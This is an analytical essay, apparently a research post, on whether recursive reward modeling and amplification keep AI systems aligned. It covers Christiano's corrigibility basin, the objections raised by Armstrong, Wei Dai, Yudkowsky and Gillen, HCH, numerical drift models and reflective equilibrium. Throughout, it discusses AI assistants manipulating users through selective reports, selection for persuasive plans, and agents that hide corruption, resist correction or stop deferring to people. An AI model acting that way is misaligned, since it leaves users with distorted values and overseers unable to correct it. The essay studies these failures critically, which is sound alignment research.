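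Christiano argues that an agent pursuing its own goals would build successors with the same goals, so if it had learned a distorted version of the user's preferences, the distortion would persist or get worse. A corrigible agent would want its successors to share the *user's* preferences. Even if it has some of them wrong, it knows that the user would like the errors fixed. Agents that start close enough to the user's preferences should therefore move closer, and Christiano calls this neighborhood a broad basin of attraction. He thinks building a series of AI systems could be like walking along the bottom of a ravine, whereas he says the usual view likens it to walking along a balance beam, where one slip means a fall.

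Christiano accepts that values may drift as a person and their agents become a more powerful team. But he argues that the team will keep trying to notice and correct the drift unless it is large enough to destroy corrigibility. If he is right, this self-correction would repair the induction argument for recursive reward modeling, which fails if the margin of error widens a little at each step. Only corrigibility would have to survive each step, because the team would fix smaller errors along the way.

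The argument requires that the assistant wants to reveal its faults, that it can detect them, and that the user acts on what it reveals. If each premise holds independently for 90% of faults, correction removes 0.9³, or 73%, of the gap at each level. If the carry-over would otherwise be 1 and each level adds 0.02, the gap settles at 0.007 instead of growing without limit. If each premise holds for only half of faults, the gap still settles, at 0.14.

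So the premises needn't hold perfectly, but they must hold for every kind of fault. Suppose a quarter of the new distortion at each level is a taste for brisk pacing that nobody regards as a fault, while the process removes 73% of everything else. After ten levels, the correctable part of the gap is below 0.006 and the pacing part is 0.05, about 90% of the total.

Christiano says that the argument is "not at all formal" and grants some exceptions. An agent that learns corrigibility from examples can fail on unusual inputs, as it can with anything else it learns. An agent might also accept correction only because it shares the user's long-term values and thinks correction serves them, in which case a slight difference in values would turn it against the user.

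It's also hard to say what counts as close enough. In a 2020 discussion, the researcher Steven Byrnes imagined an agent that does whatever its supervisor wants, except that it won't let Amazonian frogs go extinct. It seems more than 99.9% corrigible, since the frogs will almost never come up, but it would resist any attempt to remove the exception. Byrnes suggested that such an exception might arise if an agent learned how much its supervisor loves her best friend, came to care about the friend too, and resolved to help with anything except hurting the friend. The reply was that an intelligent agent knows how to keep its goals stable, so one with a 95% correct idea of corrigibility would help people reach 100%. Byrnes wasn't sure that agents would learn to do this before they became dangerous.

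### Armstrong's objections

In 2018, Stuart Armstrong published a critique of amplification that didn't take corrigibility into account. He began by arguing that almost nothing is aligned unconditionally. A spam filter, for example, is aligned as long as it can't influence who sends or receives messages. At best, a step of amplification preserves alignment on the old tasks with the old powers, but the new agent has harder tasks and more options.

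In recursive reward modeling, the same objection applies to the assistant's help. Reports that were good enough for judging short stories may be inadequate for judging a 600-page novel written by an agent trained on thousands of verdicts based on such reports.

Armstrong's next objection was that the agents who summarize information and predict outcomes could push the person to almost any decision. A bias shared by all the agents would be enough, without any lying or conspiracy, because people's preferences are incomplete, contradictory and easy to influence. Perhaps every way of summarizing changes what the person wants. Someone who values friendship but never spells out what it involves could end up approving a world in which an empty ritual has replaced it. In the experiments with faces and conversation themes, AI help moved people's judgments without any intent to manipulate. This supports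 the general point, but it doesn't show that an assistant could push people to any verdict.

Armstrong also thought that selection would make agents more persuasive. Suppose the person asks several agents for a plan and stops at the first plan they like, and developers train the next agent to produce similar plans. This rewards whatever gets a plan accepted quickly. He expected agents to become extremely good at manipulating the person within about four levels.

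That speed requires strong selection. Suppose 10% of the first agent's plans are slick, meaning they persuade people by presentation alone, and the user accepts 90% of the slick plans and 60% of the others. If each new agent imitates the accepted plans, the slick share rises to 14% after one round and 36% after four. If the user accepts only 30% of the other plans, the slick share reaches 90% after four rounds. An assistant that exposes the trick could reverse this. If its warnings cut the acceptance of slick plans to 40%, against 60% for the others, the slick share falls to 2% after four rounds. But the same selection also produced the assistant that gives the warnings. Looking for corrupted agents may not help either, in Armstrong's view, because a corrupted agent may find it easier than an honest one to show no signs of corruption.

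Armstrong described the process as a random walk through possible minds, since nobody has specified what the final agent should be like. Each step passes some imperfect local test, and he saw no reason to expect a good end point. A literal random walk would be one of the milder outcomes, because random errors partly cancel, whereas selection for persuasiveness produces errors in the same direction every time.

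Wei Dai replied that Armstrong had missed the role of corrigibility. An AI system with slightly wrong values has a reason to manipulate people into accepting them, or to stop people from switching it off. An error in learning corrigibility would presumably have to be bigger to produce the same behavior. Wei Dai added that this tolerance for error "may well be a mirage," and that the scheme fails if the person in the loop doesn't want to keep the user in control, as a religious fanatic might not.

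The reply works best against deliberate manipulation. It works less well against selection, because training on acceptance can change an agent's motives, whatever they were at the start. An assistant that sincerely wants to help can also still steer a user by what it chooses to include in a report.

### Corrigible to which user?

Armstrong (2018), in *The limits of corrigibility*, responded with the example of an aging billionaire who, while dividing his money among his grandnephews, asks his valet for the family photo albums. He won't have time to look through them all, so the valet could sway him by putting certain photos on top. A corrigible valet would choose a representative selection. But suppose he instead wants to give the money to charity and has only vague ideas about what makes a charity good. Any way of educating him, whether it focuses on administrative costs or on animals, will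 shape what he ends up valuing. Armstrong concluded that a powerful assistant can't be corrigible in such cases without working out what people truly value, and that once it has done so, corrigibility adds little.

Christiano answered in the comments that the test should be what the assistant is trying to do. A user can ask the assistant what it hopes to achieve in a conversation. If it says it wants the user to believe something, the user can object, and it will change its behavior. If it hides its aim, it has to keep up the deception through every follow-up question, which is a much more blatant failure. Armstrong replied that it's easy to mislead people with true answers.

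Wei Dai described a harder case, in which an honest assistant believes the user should reconsider some value. It offers to present the best arguments on each side and answers every question truthfully. But it gives certain types of argument too much weight, and its efforts to explain them clearly also make them very convincing. The user adopts the wrong value, and no amount of questioning reveals the error.

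This raised the question of whether an assistant should be corrigible to the user as they were at the start or as they are now. Christiano said it had to be the current user, since otherwise there is no basin. If the assistant convinces the user of something false, nothing pulls either of them back to the original belief. Wei Dai pointed out that the assistant can then move the basin itself, so small errors about how users want their values to change could compound. Christiano agreed that corrigibility doesn't solve this problem, but gave it lower priority. He thought it plausible that the social changes of the last few centuries had caused a larger shift in people's values that they wouldn't endorse than AI will.

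This is a serious concession because target drift is measured from what the *original* user would want. Suppose that at each level, the assistant's standard moves halfway toward the user's, and the user's moves a tenth of the way toward the assistant's. If they start 0.12 apart, the difference shrinks by 60% per level and soon vanishes, but they meet 0.02 away from where the user began. If each level also adds 0.02 of new distortion to the assistant's standard, the two settle about 0.03 apart and drift together by about 0.003 per level indefinitely. The assistant looks nearly right to the user throughout. The drift would eventually stop if something kept pulling the user back toward their original taste, such as regular reading without the assistant.

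*"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (Byrnes, 2026) discusses an idea of Christiano's that might give the earlier user more say. An agent that tries to get high ratings has a reason to manipulate the person who gives them. An "approval-directed" agent judges each plan by what the person, as they are now, would think of it. A plan to brainwash them scores badly, even though they would approve after the brainwashing. Byrnes compares this to someone who takes pride in being honest because a person they admire values honesty. They wouldn't want to win that person's approval by a trick, because they can imagine what that person would think of the trick.

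Recursive reward modeling seems to be on the wrong side of this distinction, because if the assistant's report is manipulative, the reward model learns the verdict of a manipulated user. Developers could reduce the problem by having the user approve the form of the reports beforehand. But nobody can rate the billions of plans that an agent considers, so even an approval-directed agent needs a learned substitute for the user. Byrnes, who doubts that amplification would work well, leaves open what happens when the substitute and the real person disagree.

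### Aligned parts and small steps

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2018 that a system of aligned parts needn't be aligned. He used John Searle's thought experiment about a person in a closed room who answers messages in Chinese by following rules, without understanding the language. If one of the replies is a dinner order, the person's taste in food doesn't affect it. In the same way, good people who each carry out one small step of a computation can't keep it aligned if none of them understands what it is doing. If agents that know only arithmetic, and can learn some algebra in a day, somehow combined to use an advanced method for training neural networks, no single agent could tell whether the system was using it to do good or harm.

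Christiano thought misalignment comes from specific optimization pressures. He wanted to start with weak agents that don't optimize for anything harmful, combine them in ways that add ability without adding harmful optimization, and repeat. He agreed that aligned agents could still carry out unaligned optimization together, in which case amplification would have achieved nothing.

In recursive reward modeling, the user at least sees reports on all the parts, but those reports can still miss problems in how the parts interact. In the computer chip example from Leike's interview, the helper on speed reports that the chip is very fast at full power, and the helper on heat reports that it stays cool in normal use. Both are right, but the chip melts at full power. An engineer would probably think to ask about this, but in a less familiar field, it might not occur to either the user or the helpers.

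In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Wei Dai (2018) argues that dividing up the work could also damage corrigibility. Translators use knowledge that they can't put into words and can only apply when they see a whole sentence in context. Being helpful may depend on similar knowledge. Agents that see only small pieces of the work may take requests too literally and misjudge what the user needs, but larger pieces could contain something that corrupts the person the agents learn from.

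Christiano treated many such failures as incompetence. An agent that hacks a bank because it doesn't realize its owner would mind has made a mistake, but it hasn't tried to avoid correction. In the comments under Wei Dai's post, Christiano still hoped to establish the basin. He planned to reliably avoid incorrigible behavior, determine "whether and in what sense" this creates a basin, and make agents competent enough to be in it.

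This problem directly affects the narrow assistants in recursive reward modeling. A spelling checker with no hidden motives may still never mention copied scenes, because it has no information that a reader would care about them.

Yudkowsky also pointed out that it's much easier to check that a system does what you want than to check that it does nothing else. For example, anyone can test whether a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but it's far harder to rule out that the program also manipulates the computer's memory to send cell phone signals. An exact imitation of a trustworthy person would avoid this problem, which was what interested Yudkowsky most about amplification. Christiano thought exact imitation was implausible. He planned to rely on a smarter overseer with some view of the agent's reasoning, and on ways to find the situations in which the agent would fail. If either turned out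 to be impossible, he said, he would be largely convinced that he was "doomed." Recursive reward modeling faces this problem because it trains agents to maximize a score rather than to imitate anyone, and the user depends on the assistant to find any unwanted behavior.

In another exchange, Christiano argued that nobody has to align a very powerful system from scratch. Before people build an aligned system with an IQ of 200, they can build one with an IQ of 199, which can help with the next. He saw alignment as an invariant to preserve through many small steps. Yudkowsky doubted that small steps could achieve what nobody knows how to do directly. He wasn't convinced that a government would be any less corrupt if voters chose representatives slightly smarter than themselves, who chose others slightly smarter again, and so on. Christiano compared his aim to encryption software, which takes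 effort to get right but then keeps working with longer keys as computers get faster. He put the chance that alignment scales this way at over a third, and thought Yudkowsky put it below a tenth.

Small steps don't reduce drift by themselves. With a carry-over of 1, twenty steps that each add 0.01 produce the same gap as ten that each add 0.02. Small steps do help if an assistant finds it easier to spot faults in an agent slightly more capable than itself. That seems likely for mistakes and for tricks the new agent hides, but less likely for a taste the two agents share, especially since agents one small step apart may have more blind spots in common. The steps in recursive reward modeling may also be fairly large, because each level has a new task, and writing a novel takes more than being slightly better at summarizing plots.

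### The faults that testing doesn't reveal

Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, argues that the image of a basin hides how correction works in practice. Engineers test a system, find a fault, work out its cause and design a fix. For example, shipbuilders who can test a new kind of cargo ship only on a lake will soon fix the leaks and the drag. But whether the ship survives an ocean storm after ten years of wear depends on weaknesses that no lake test reveals, so the builders need a good understanding of how the ocean differs from the lake.

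Gillen thinks AI developers lack that understanding. They can usually make a bad behavior disappear by adding training examples, but they can't tell whether they have removed its cause or just taught the system to pass the test. Once they have dealt with the visible faults, the process "runs out of fuel" with the main problems unsolved. Gillen accepts that every fault caught improves the odds a little but considers this route to advanced AI almost certain to fail. It would be better for engineers to notice their limits, pause, and look for designs they can understand.

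Gillen argues that a cooperative AI system makes little difference here, because it is also guessing how it will behave in conditions it hasn't met. One example is a person who behaves well by imagining what a mentor would say. Someone who knows the mentor's blind spots can avoid everything the mentor would notice and still do things the mentor would reject on reflection. A reward model trained on thousands of verdicts is much like that imagined mentor, since it learns what the user overlooks as well as what the user likes.

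Several readers disagreed. One asked why a system couldn't report a problem as it began to run into it. Gillen thought this possible but said that most of the relevant changes are sudden, as when someone realizes that they don't endorse one of their habits. In another reply, a reader pointed out that habits take a long time to change, and that people often lose their religion in stages. Gillen agreed that this was a decent analogy, with the developers as a pastor who sometimes notices the doubts in time.

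A further objection was that a capable system that knows it doesn't fully understand people's interests would keep gathering evidence about them, and would do more of the correcting itself as it improved. Gillen answered that such a system stops deferring to people once it thinks it has learned enough, so they could no longer fix a mistake in its design.

Some people who had been more hopeful have moved toward Gillen's view. One commenter who had partly relied on the basin idea agreed that "there really isn't much of a basin," though roughly human-level systems might still give useful help. Max Harms, whose 2024 proposal to make corrigibility an AI system's only goal also uses the basin image, says large design changes have a big chance of knocking a system out of it.

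The comparison with ships doesn't quite fit recursive reward modeling, which moves to harder conditions gradually, so each level is a chance to find new faults. But the user also becomes less able to see faults at each level, so the later tests depend increasingly on which faults the assistants detect and whether they report them.

### What a novelist's assistant would report

*A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022) asks whether Christiano's argument might apply to human values as well as to corrigibility. One response was that the basin is probably very wide in some directions and very thin in others. That seems a reasonable guess for the novelists too. Suppose the assistant really does want to help. Its effect would still differ from fault to fault:

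| Fault | Does the assistant detect it? | Does the user see it as a fault? | Likely course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelled words | Yes | Yes | Shrinks quickly |
| A contradiction between chapters 4 and 30 | If it is capable enough | Yes | Shrinks as assistants improve |
| Scenes copied from another book | Only if the check is part of its job | Yes | Persists until someone asks |
| Too much weight on brisk pacing | No, since it shares the preference | No, if their taste has shifted too | Persists or grows |

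The basin argument is convincing for spelling errors and contradictions, because better assistants find more of them and users are glad to hear about them. But the breakdown of the task leaves out copied scenes. A broadly corrigible assistant might mention these unprompted, which is a reason to give at least one assistant a wider job than checking a single aspect.

The preference for brisk pacing is different because the assistant's standard for a good novel already includes it. If asked whether its reports have any faults, the assistant would not mention this one. Making the assistant more honest wouldn't help, nor would making it better at comparing novels with that standard.

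An assistant with access to old verdicts could still report the change, however. It could tell the user that they used to finish slow chapters and now mark them down, and ask whether they are happy about that. It would only have to detect the difference, without knowing which taste is better. The current user might well say yes, since their taste has shifted, so it would make sense to ask readers who have never used the assistant the same question.

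The first premise, that the assistant wants to reveal its faults, may also be hard to maintain in training. If users rate reports lower when the assistant admits past mistakes, the reward model learns to give such admissions low scores, and the next assistant makes fewer of them. Developers would have to reward accurate admissions separately.

Most of this dispute rests on analogies, but researchers could test parts of it. They could train one assistant to miss contradictions and another to overrate short chapters, then ask each what the user should watch out for. If the first assistant reported its fault much more often than the second, and the gap persisted in more capable assistants, self-correction would mainly catch the faults that users could most easily have found without it.

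## What the limit of the recursion would represent

Self-correction, if it works, brings each target closer to the user's reflective intent. But a process can correct most errors and still settle on a target that differs from that intent. To say where the series would end up, we need to describe the target after a very large number of levels.

### Hubinger's tree and HCH

Hubinger describes the limit by unrolling the training process, so that each earlier round becomes a layer of a tree. He starts with imitative amplification, a version of Christiano's scheme in which the model only copies people. Let Amp(M) be a person who answers a question with access to a model M. Developers repeatedly train M to give the same answers as Amp(M). The limit is a fixed point, M = Amp(M), where M answers every question as Amp(M) would. Christiano calls it HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH."

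HCH amounts to an enormous tree of people asking each other questions. Someone judging whether a 600-page novel is coherent might ask 20 others about 30 pages each, and each of them could ask more people about single scenes. Developers could never reach this limit exactly, since that would take infinite data and an infinitely large model. HCH might also be unsafe, because the people in it could follow a bad policy by accident or on purpose. But the tree contains only people, so anyone predicting its answers can start from how people behave, which developers can influence by choosing and instructing them.

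The tree for recursive reward modeling alternates between people and models. The newest model, M, maximizes the reward learned from a person who consults an older model, M′. That model maximizes the reward learned from a person who consults M″, and so on. If we ask whether a novel is good, HCH returns what some arrangement of readers would say, while the reward-modeling tree returns the report that best pleases a reader who has been reading reports selected in the same way.

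Hubinger finds this tree much harder to characterize. A model that imitates people does roughly what they would do, but a model that maximizes a score may do something no person would think of. He doesn't know what even a single round of reward modeling leads to in the limit. That depends on how good the person's feedback is, whether the agent can trick that person, and whether the reward model starts to pursue its own aims. The tree contains many such limits, some of which could involve deception, and Hubinger calls it "a very open question" whether the whole tree is aligned.

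The same feature could make the tree more capable than HCH, because the tree can use ideas that no person would have come up with. But some ideas only sound good. People will notice if these fail as soon as someone tries them, but if they take years to fail, training for approval will look better than it is. Hubinger also worries that models which care about the tree's final output might compete for control of it. For example, a plot summarizer that preferred some novels to others could slant its summaries to get its favorites approved.

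He mentions a way to recover HCH in a closely related scheme, where each model directly maximizes a person's approval. The person would score each answer by how closely it matches what they would have done before seeing it, so the model would get the most reward by imitating the person. This removes the incentive to produce answers that merely sound good, but it also removes the reason for training on judgments. A novel-writing model trained this way would get the most reward for the book that the user would have written with the previous assistant's help.

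Leike and colleagues suggest another way to think about an idealized recursion, using formulas from logic. At level 1, the agent looks for a novel x that the user approves, which corresponds to the formula ∃x φ(x), "there is an x such that φ(x)." At level 2, an assistant responds to the novel with y before the user decides, and the formula becomes

∃x ∀y φ(x, y)

The formula means there is a novel that the user approves no matter what the assistant says about it. Each further level of recursion adds another "there is" or "for all." If every agent played its part perfectly, the formula alone would define the target, and it wouldn't matter which assistant came first.

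That would be a demanding standard. A good novel would fail it if any response, however misleading, could turn the user against the novel, although another agent could answer that response at the next level. The analogy also treats φ, the user's verdict, as a fixed formula. If the user's taste changes as they read the assistants' reports, φ differs at each level, and the formula no longer defines a single target.

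### A different task at every level

Strictly, a fixed point is defined only if the same step repeats. Hubinger meets this condition by treating all the agents as one agent at different times, but in Leike and colleagues' basic procedure each level has its own task.

A strict hierarchy of tasks has exactly one fixed point and can't cycle, as long as the user's own standards stay the same. This holds even if the carry-over is above 1, so only the size of the gap at the top is in question. Suppose people judge chapter summaries unaided, book summaries with the help of the chapter summarizer, and novels with the help of the book summarizer. With a carry-over of 0.9 and a new distortion of 0.02 at each level, the three gaps are 0.020, 0.038 and 0.054. Repeating all the training gives the same gaps, because people still judge the chapter summaries unaided and the other gaps follow from that one.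 Even if developers start with three badly biased agents, the gaps reach these values within three rounds.

Suppose instead that the assistance forms a loop, with the novelist also helping people judge chapter summaries by explaining what each chapter contributes to the book. Each gap then feeds into the next around the loop, and with repeated training all three rise to 0.20. At a carry-over of 1.1, they grow without limit. Such loops could easily arise unplanned, since Leike and colleagues think it may be more practical to train all the agents jointly. The successive rounds of novelists are the simplest kind of loop.

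### When reflective intent attracts

The novelists can end up at the user's reflective intent only if that intent is a fixed point of the recursion. This means that a user helped by an assistant whose standard is exactly right must give verdicts that produce a novelist with the same standard. In the carry-over model, this requires b = 0. If every level adds some new distortion, the novelists can at best end up at a fixed point near the user's intent.

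Reflective intent must also attract, meaning that small gaps shrink. Suppose an assistant that slightly overrates brisk pacing shows the user mostly brisk novels, and the user's taste overshoots the assistant's. The effect weakens as the novels run out of description to cut. A simple formula with this shape is

d(k+1) = 1.5·d(k) − 0.5·d(k)³

A gap of zero stays at zero, so reflective intent is a fixed point. But starting slightly to either side gives very different results:

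| Steps | Start at −0.05 | Start at 0 | Start at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.17 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 6 | −0.52 | 0 | 0.52 |
| 9 | −0.98 | 0 | 0.98 |

Near a fixed point, each step multiplies the distance from it by roughly the slope of the formula there, so the slope acts as a local carry-over. A fixed point attracts if the slope is between −1 and 1 and repels if it is outside that range. Here the slope is 1.5 at a gap of zero, which repels, and 0 at gaps of 1 and −1, which both attract. A better first assistant, with a gap of 0.001 instead of 0.05, only delays the outcome by about ten steps.

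Read literally, the induction argument holds in this example, but that is nearly useless, because even the smallest error at the start grows.

Even when reflective intent is an attractor, it may attract only targets that start close to it. With the formula d(k+1) = 0.5·d(k) + 0.5·d(k)³, the boundary is at a gap of 1, so a gap of 0.9 shrinks to below 0.09 in six steps, while a gap of 1.1 grows to about 2.5 in three. Christiano's claim about corrigibility is in effect that the boundary is far from the intended target, so a rough first attempt will do. Developers who had seen only the series that started at 0.9 could not tell how close it had been to the boundary.

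### A single end point that is wrong

If the recursion is a contraction, it has exactly one fixed point, and every series of targets converges to it. The proof uses only the distances between targets, which shrink at every step. It doesn't depend on how far any target is from what the user would want on reflection, just as the convergence proof for self-rewarding models doesn't depend on which answer is right.

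The user would also endorse the wrong end point. Let T be the standard that the assistant and the novelist share, and R the user's reflective intent. In the carry-over model, the user's assisted judgments favor the standard

V = a·T + (1 − a)·R + b

With a = 0.9 and b = 0.02, we can work out what the user would say about three novelists:

| Excess weight on brisk pacing | What the assisted user wants |
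|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 more |
| 0.10 | 0.01 more |
| 0.20 | No change |

The user is slightly dissatisfied with the novelist that matches their reflective intent and fully satisfied with the one furthest from it. Approval therefore rises across the series as the target gets worse. At 0.20, the target is performatively stable because it predicts the verdicts it helps to produce.

### No single end point

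A series might also never settle. Its target could wander at random, as Armstrong imagined, or it could keep moving in a perfectly regular way. Suppose an assistant that overrates pace leaves the user wanting more plot twists, while one that overrates twists leaves them tired of brisk books. If x is the excess weight on pace and y the excess weight on twists, let

x(k+1) = 0.8·x(k) − 0.6·y(k)

y(k+1) = 0.6·x(k) + 0.8·y(k)

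If the target starts with an excess of 0.10 on pace and none on twists, the next three pairs of excesses are (0.080, 0.060), (0.028, 0.096) and (−0.035, 0.094). The target circles the user's reflective intent and never returns to the same point. After five steps, the novels are too slow by almost as much as they were too brisk at the start. The target's distance from the intent stays at 0.10 throughout, so a developer who tracked only that distance would see no drift.

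Alternatively, every series might settle, but at different limits. In the earlier example where zero repels, the sign of a tiny initial error determines whether the novels end up far too brisk or far too slow. Either outcome would look stable, and the user in each case would approve of it.

In the extreme case, the user adopts and passes on whatever the assistant concludes about the novel, which makes every possible standard a fixed point. The same can happen in HCH. If everyone in the tree simply repeats the answer they receive, M = Amp(M) is true of any model, and we can no longer learn anything about what people think from the equation.

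In a real series, such a user would preserve the first agent's standard. That might not be bad, since the user judged that agent's work without help. But any new distortion that training adds would accumulate in full, because the carry-over is now 1.

### What could tell them apart

The last user's approval can't be used to tell these outcomes apart. The last agent learned from that user's verdicts, so if training works, the user will approve of it wherever the series is heading. Low approval would be a sign that training had failed, but high approval isn't evidence that the target is right.

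Developers could learn more by running the recursion twice, once with a first assistant that overrates pace and once with one that underrates it. A contraction would bring the two runs together. The starting errors should be in opposite directions because runs that start with errors in the same direction can agree misleadingly. In the example where zero repels, runs that start at 0.05 and 0.10 both end up near 1.

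Developers could also use two runs to measure the carry-over at each level, even if it changes, because new distortion that is the same in both runs cancels out when we subtract one target from the other. In the earlier example, carry-over was 0.5 at level 2 and rose by 0.05 per level. If the first assistants are 0.50 apart, the runs are 0.25 apart at level 2, 0.1375 at level 3 and 0.0825 at level 4. Dividing each figure by the one before gives the correct carry-over values of 0.5, 0.55 and 0.6, whereas the estimate from a single run was wrong. In practice, each run would have random errors, so developers would need several runs from each starting point.

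Even if every series reaches the same end point, that end point may be wrong. To find out, developers need some evidence of what users thought before any assistant influenced them. They could ask users to judge a set of chapters and short stories at the start, keep the verdicts, and later check how well the final reward model predicts them.

In the carry-over model with a = 0.9 and b = 0.02, the final target is 0.20 too brisk. If the new distortion is entirely the user's own bias, their early verdicts are already 0.02 too brisk, so the comparison reveals a gap of only 0.18. It misses the other 0.02 because that bias is in both sets of verdicts.

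| Outcome | Last user approves? | Runs from opposite starts | Match with early verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective intent attracts | Yes | Meet | Good, except where the user has learned something |
| One wrong target attracts | Yes | Meet | Poor |
| Several targets attract | Yes | End up apart | Good in one run at most |
| The target circles | Yes | Stay apart | Changes from level to level |
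| The user repeats the assistant | Yes | Stay as far apart as they began | Depends on the first assistant |

Both tests have serious limits. With a carry-over of 0.9, runs that start 0.50 apart are still 0.30 apart after five more levels, so developers who stop at Leike's three to five levels would see the runs get closer but not meet. Early verdicts exist only for work that people can judge alone, but the recursion is meant for tasks that people can't judge well alone, such as designing a chip that won't overheat or writing a 600-page novel whose plot holds together.

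### Whether there is one reflective intent to miss

A poor match with early verdicts could also mean that the user has learned something, and "what the user would want on reflection" may not have a definite answer. If the same person could reflect carefully and reach different conclusions, there is no single target to measure drift against.

Philosophers have argued about this for decades in connection with reflective equilibrium, a method the political philosopher John Rawls proposed for moral questions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, people start with judgments they made when they were well informed, calm and had nothing to gain, then look for general principles that fit these judgments and adjust both until they agree. In the "wide" version, they must also consider a broad range of rival principles and arguments. For example, a reader who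 loves three brisk novels might conclude that pace is what matters, then remember a slow novel they also loved and decide that they really want tension.

Critics object that even one person may have several equilibria. Judgments and principles can fit together in more than one way, and people can change their minds even when the facts haven't changed. Rawls conceded that the result may not be unique and may depend on the course of reflection. More reflection may not solve the problem. The encyclopedia describes a 2015 study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman in which the order and wording of moral questions influenced professional philosophers' answers, and neither reflection nor expertise in the topic reduced the effect.

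*Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) uses computer simulations to study how such differences arise. Each simulated agent has a rule made up of a model case and a tolerance. The agent accepts any case similar enough to the model case. When an intuition conflicts with the rule, the agent can ignore the intuition, postpone the case, or change the model case or the tolerance.

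One of their examples also works with novels. Suppose two readers' ideal novel is brisk, funny and short with a sad ending, and they like any book that differs from it in at most one of these four ways. Both then read and love a slow, funny, short novel with a happy ending, which differs in two. Each reader makes the smallest change to the ideal that fits this reaction, but one decides that the ideal novel is slow and the other that it has a happy ending. They will now disagree about a long, brisk, funny novel with a happy ending, because it differs from the first reader's new ideal in three ways and from the second reader's in only one. They disagree even though they began with the same taste and reacted the same way to the same book.

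In the simulations, ten agents with different starting rules usually reached nearly ten different equilibria. Agents with the same starting rule also diverged, especially when they had intuitions about many cases. They reliably reached few equilibria only when they shared much more, including the order in which they considered cases and the way they resolved conflicts. But the agents could never reconsider a case once they had accepted or rejected it. Baumgaertner and Lassiter chose this restriction so that every agent would reach an equilibrium, but it may also make early choices matter more than they do for people, who can change their minds.

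*Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* tests four variants of another model, which lets agents revise their earlier judgments. The model scores each possible outcome on how well the principles account for the judgments, how simple and far-reaching the principles are, and how close the judgments stay to the original ones. The weights on these three criteria can determine which outcome wins. Suppose one outcome scores 0.9, 0.4 and 0.9, and another scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the second outcome wins by 0.79 to 0.75. If we swap the last two weights, the first wins by 0.80 to 0.76. A user's reflective intent may therefore depend on how much weight they should give their original taste, which reflection may not settle either.

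Philosophers also disagree about how much weight initial judgments deserve. Catherine Elgin gives them a presumption in their favor, because otherwise a set of beliefs could be made coherent just by leaving out whatever contradicts it. Michael DePaul gives them no priority, since someone might rightly undergo a complete conversion. Most agree that later judgments can override initial ones. If a final reward model contradicts the user's early verdicts, it needs a justification on Elgin's view, while on DePaul's the contradiction alone isn't evidence against the model.

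Elgin's worry applies directly to the wrong end point that the user endorses. The result looks like an equilibrium because the user's verdicts, the assistant's reports and the novels all fit together. But an equilibrium reflects only the arguments and examples that were considered, and the assistant strongly influences which ones the user sees. A user who has read hundreds of reports may believe they have considered everything when they have never seen the case for slow novels.

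Defenders of reflective equilibrium can reasonably answer the objection that it has no unique result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thomas Scanlon suggests tracing two conflicting equilibria back to where they diverged and asking whether either person now regrets their choice there. If neither does, both views may be equally justified, but that doesn't mean every view is. People can also learn about order and framing effects and try to compensate for them, although warnings about AI errors reduced the bias in the tissue-sample experiments without removing it.

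Reflective intent can therefore be a range of acceptable targets rather than a single target, and a target can still fall outside that range. Suppose the user could end up wanting anywhere from 0.05 less weight on brisk pacing to 0.05 more, depending on the order in which they read and think. With the same a and b as before, the gap first falls outside this range at level 3, and its limit is 0.15 beyond the nearest acceptable target. The range is probably very narrow for some questions. Readers are unlikely to conclude, however they reflect, that they want misspelled words or a villain whose motive makes no sense. The range is probably wider for pace, gloom and humor, where the assistant can also steer the user most.

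Steering within the range still matters, even though it isn't drift by this measure. If every assistant nudges the user toward whichever acceptable taste is easiest to satisfy, the user may have no complaint on reflection, but the assistants have made a choice the user might have preferred to make. It also isn't always clear, as with Armstrong's billionaire, when an order of presentation becomes a distortion.

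Researchers could estimate how wide the range is by having several groups of readers consider the same novels and arguments without an assistant, each group in a different order, and measuring how far apart the groups' average verdicts are. Other groups could then do the same with assistants from different runs of the recursion. If the assistants moved the averages further apart than the reading order did, or moved them all in the same direction, the indeterminacy of the readers' own wishes would not fully explain the difference.
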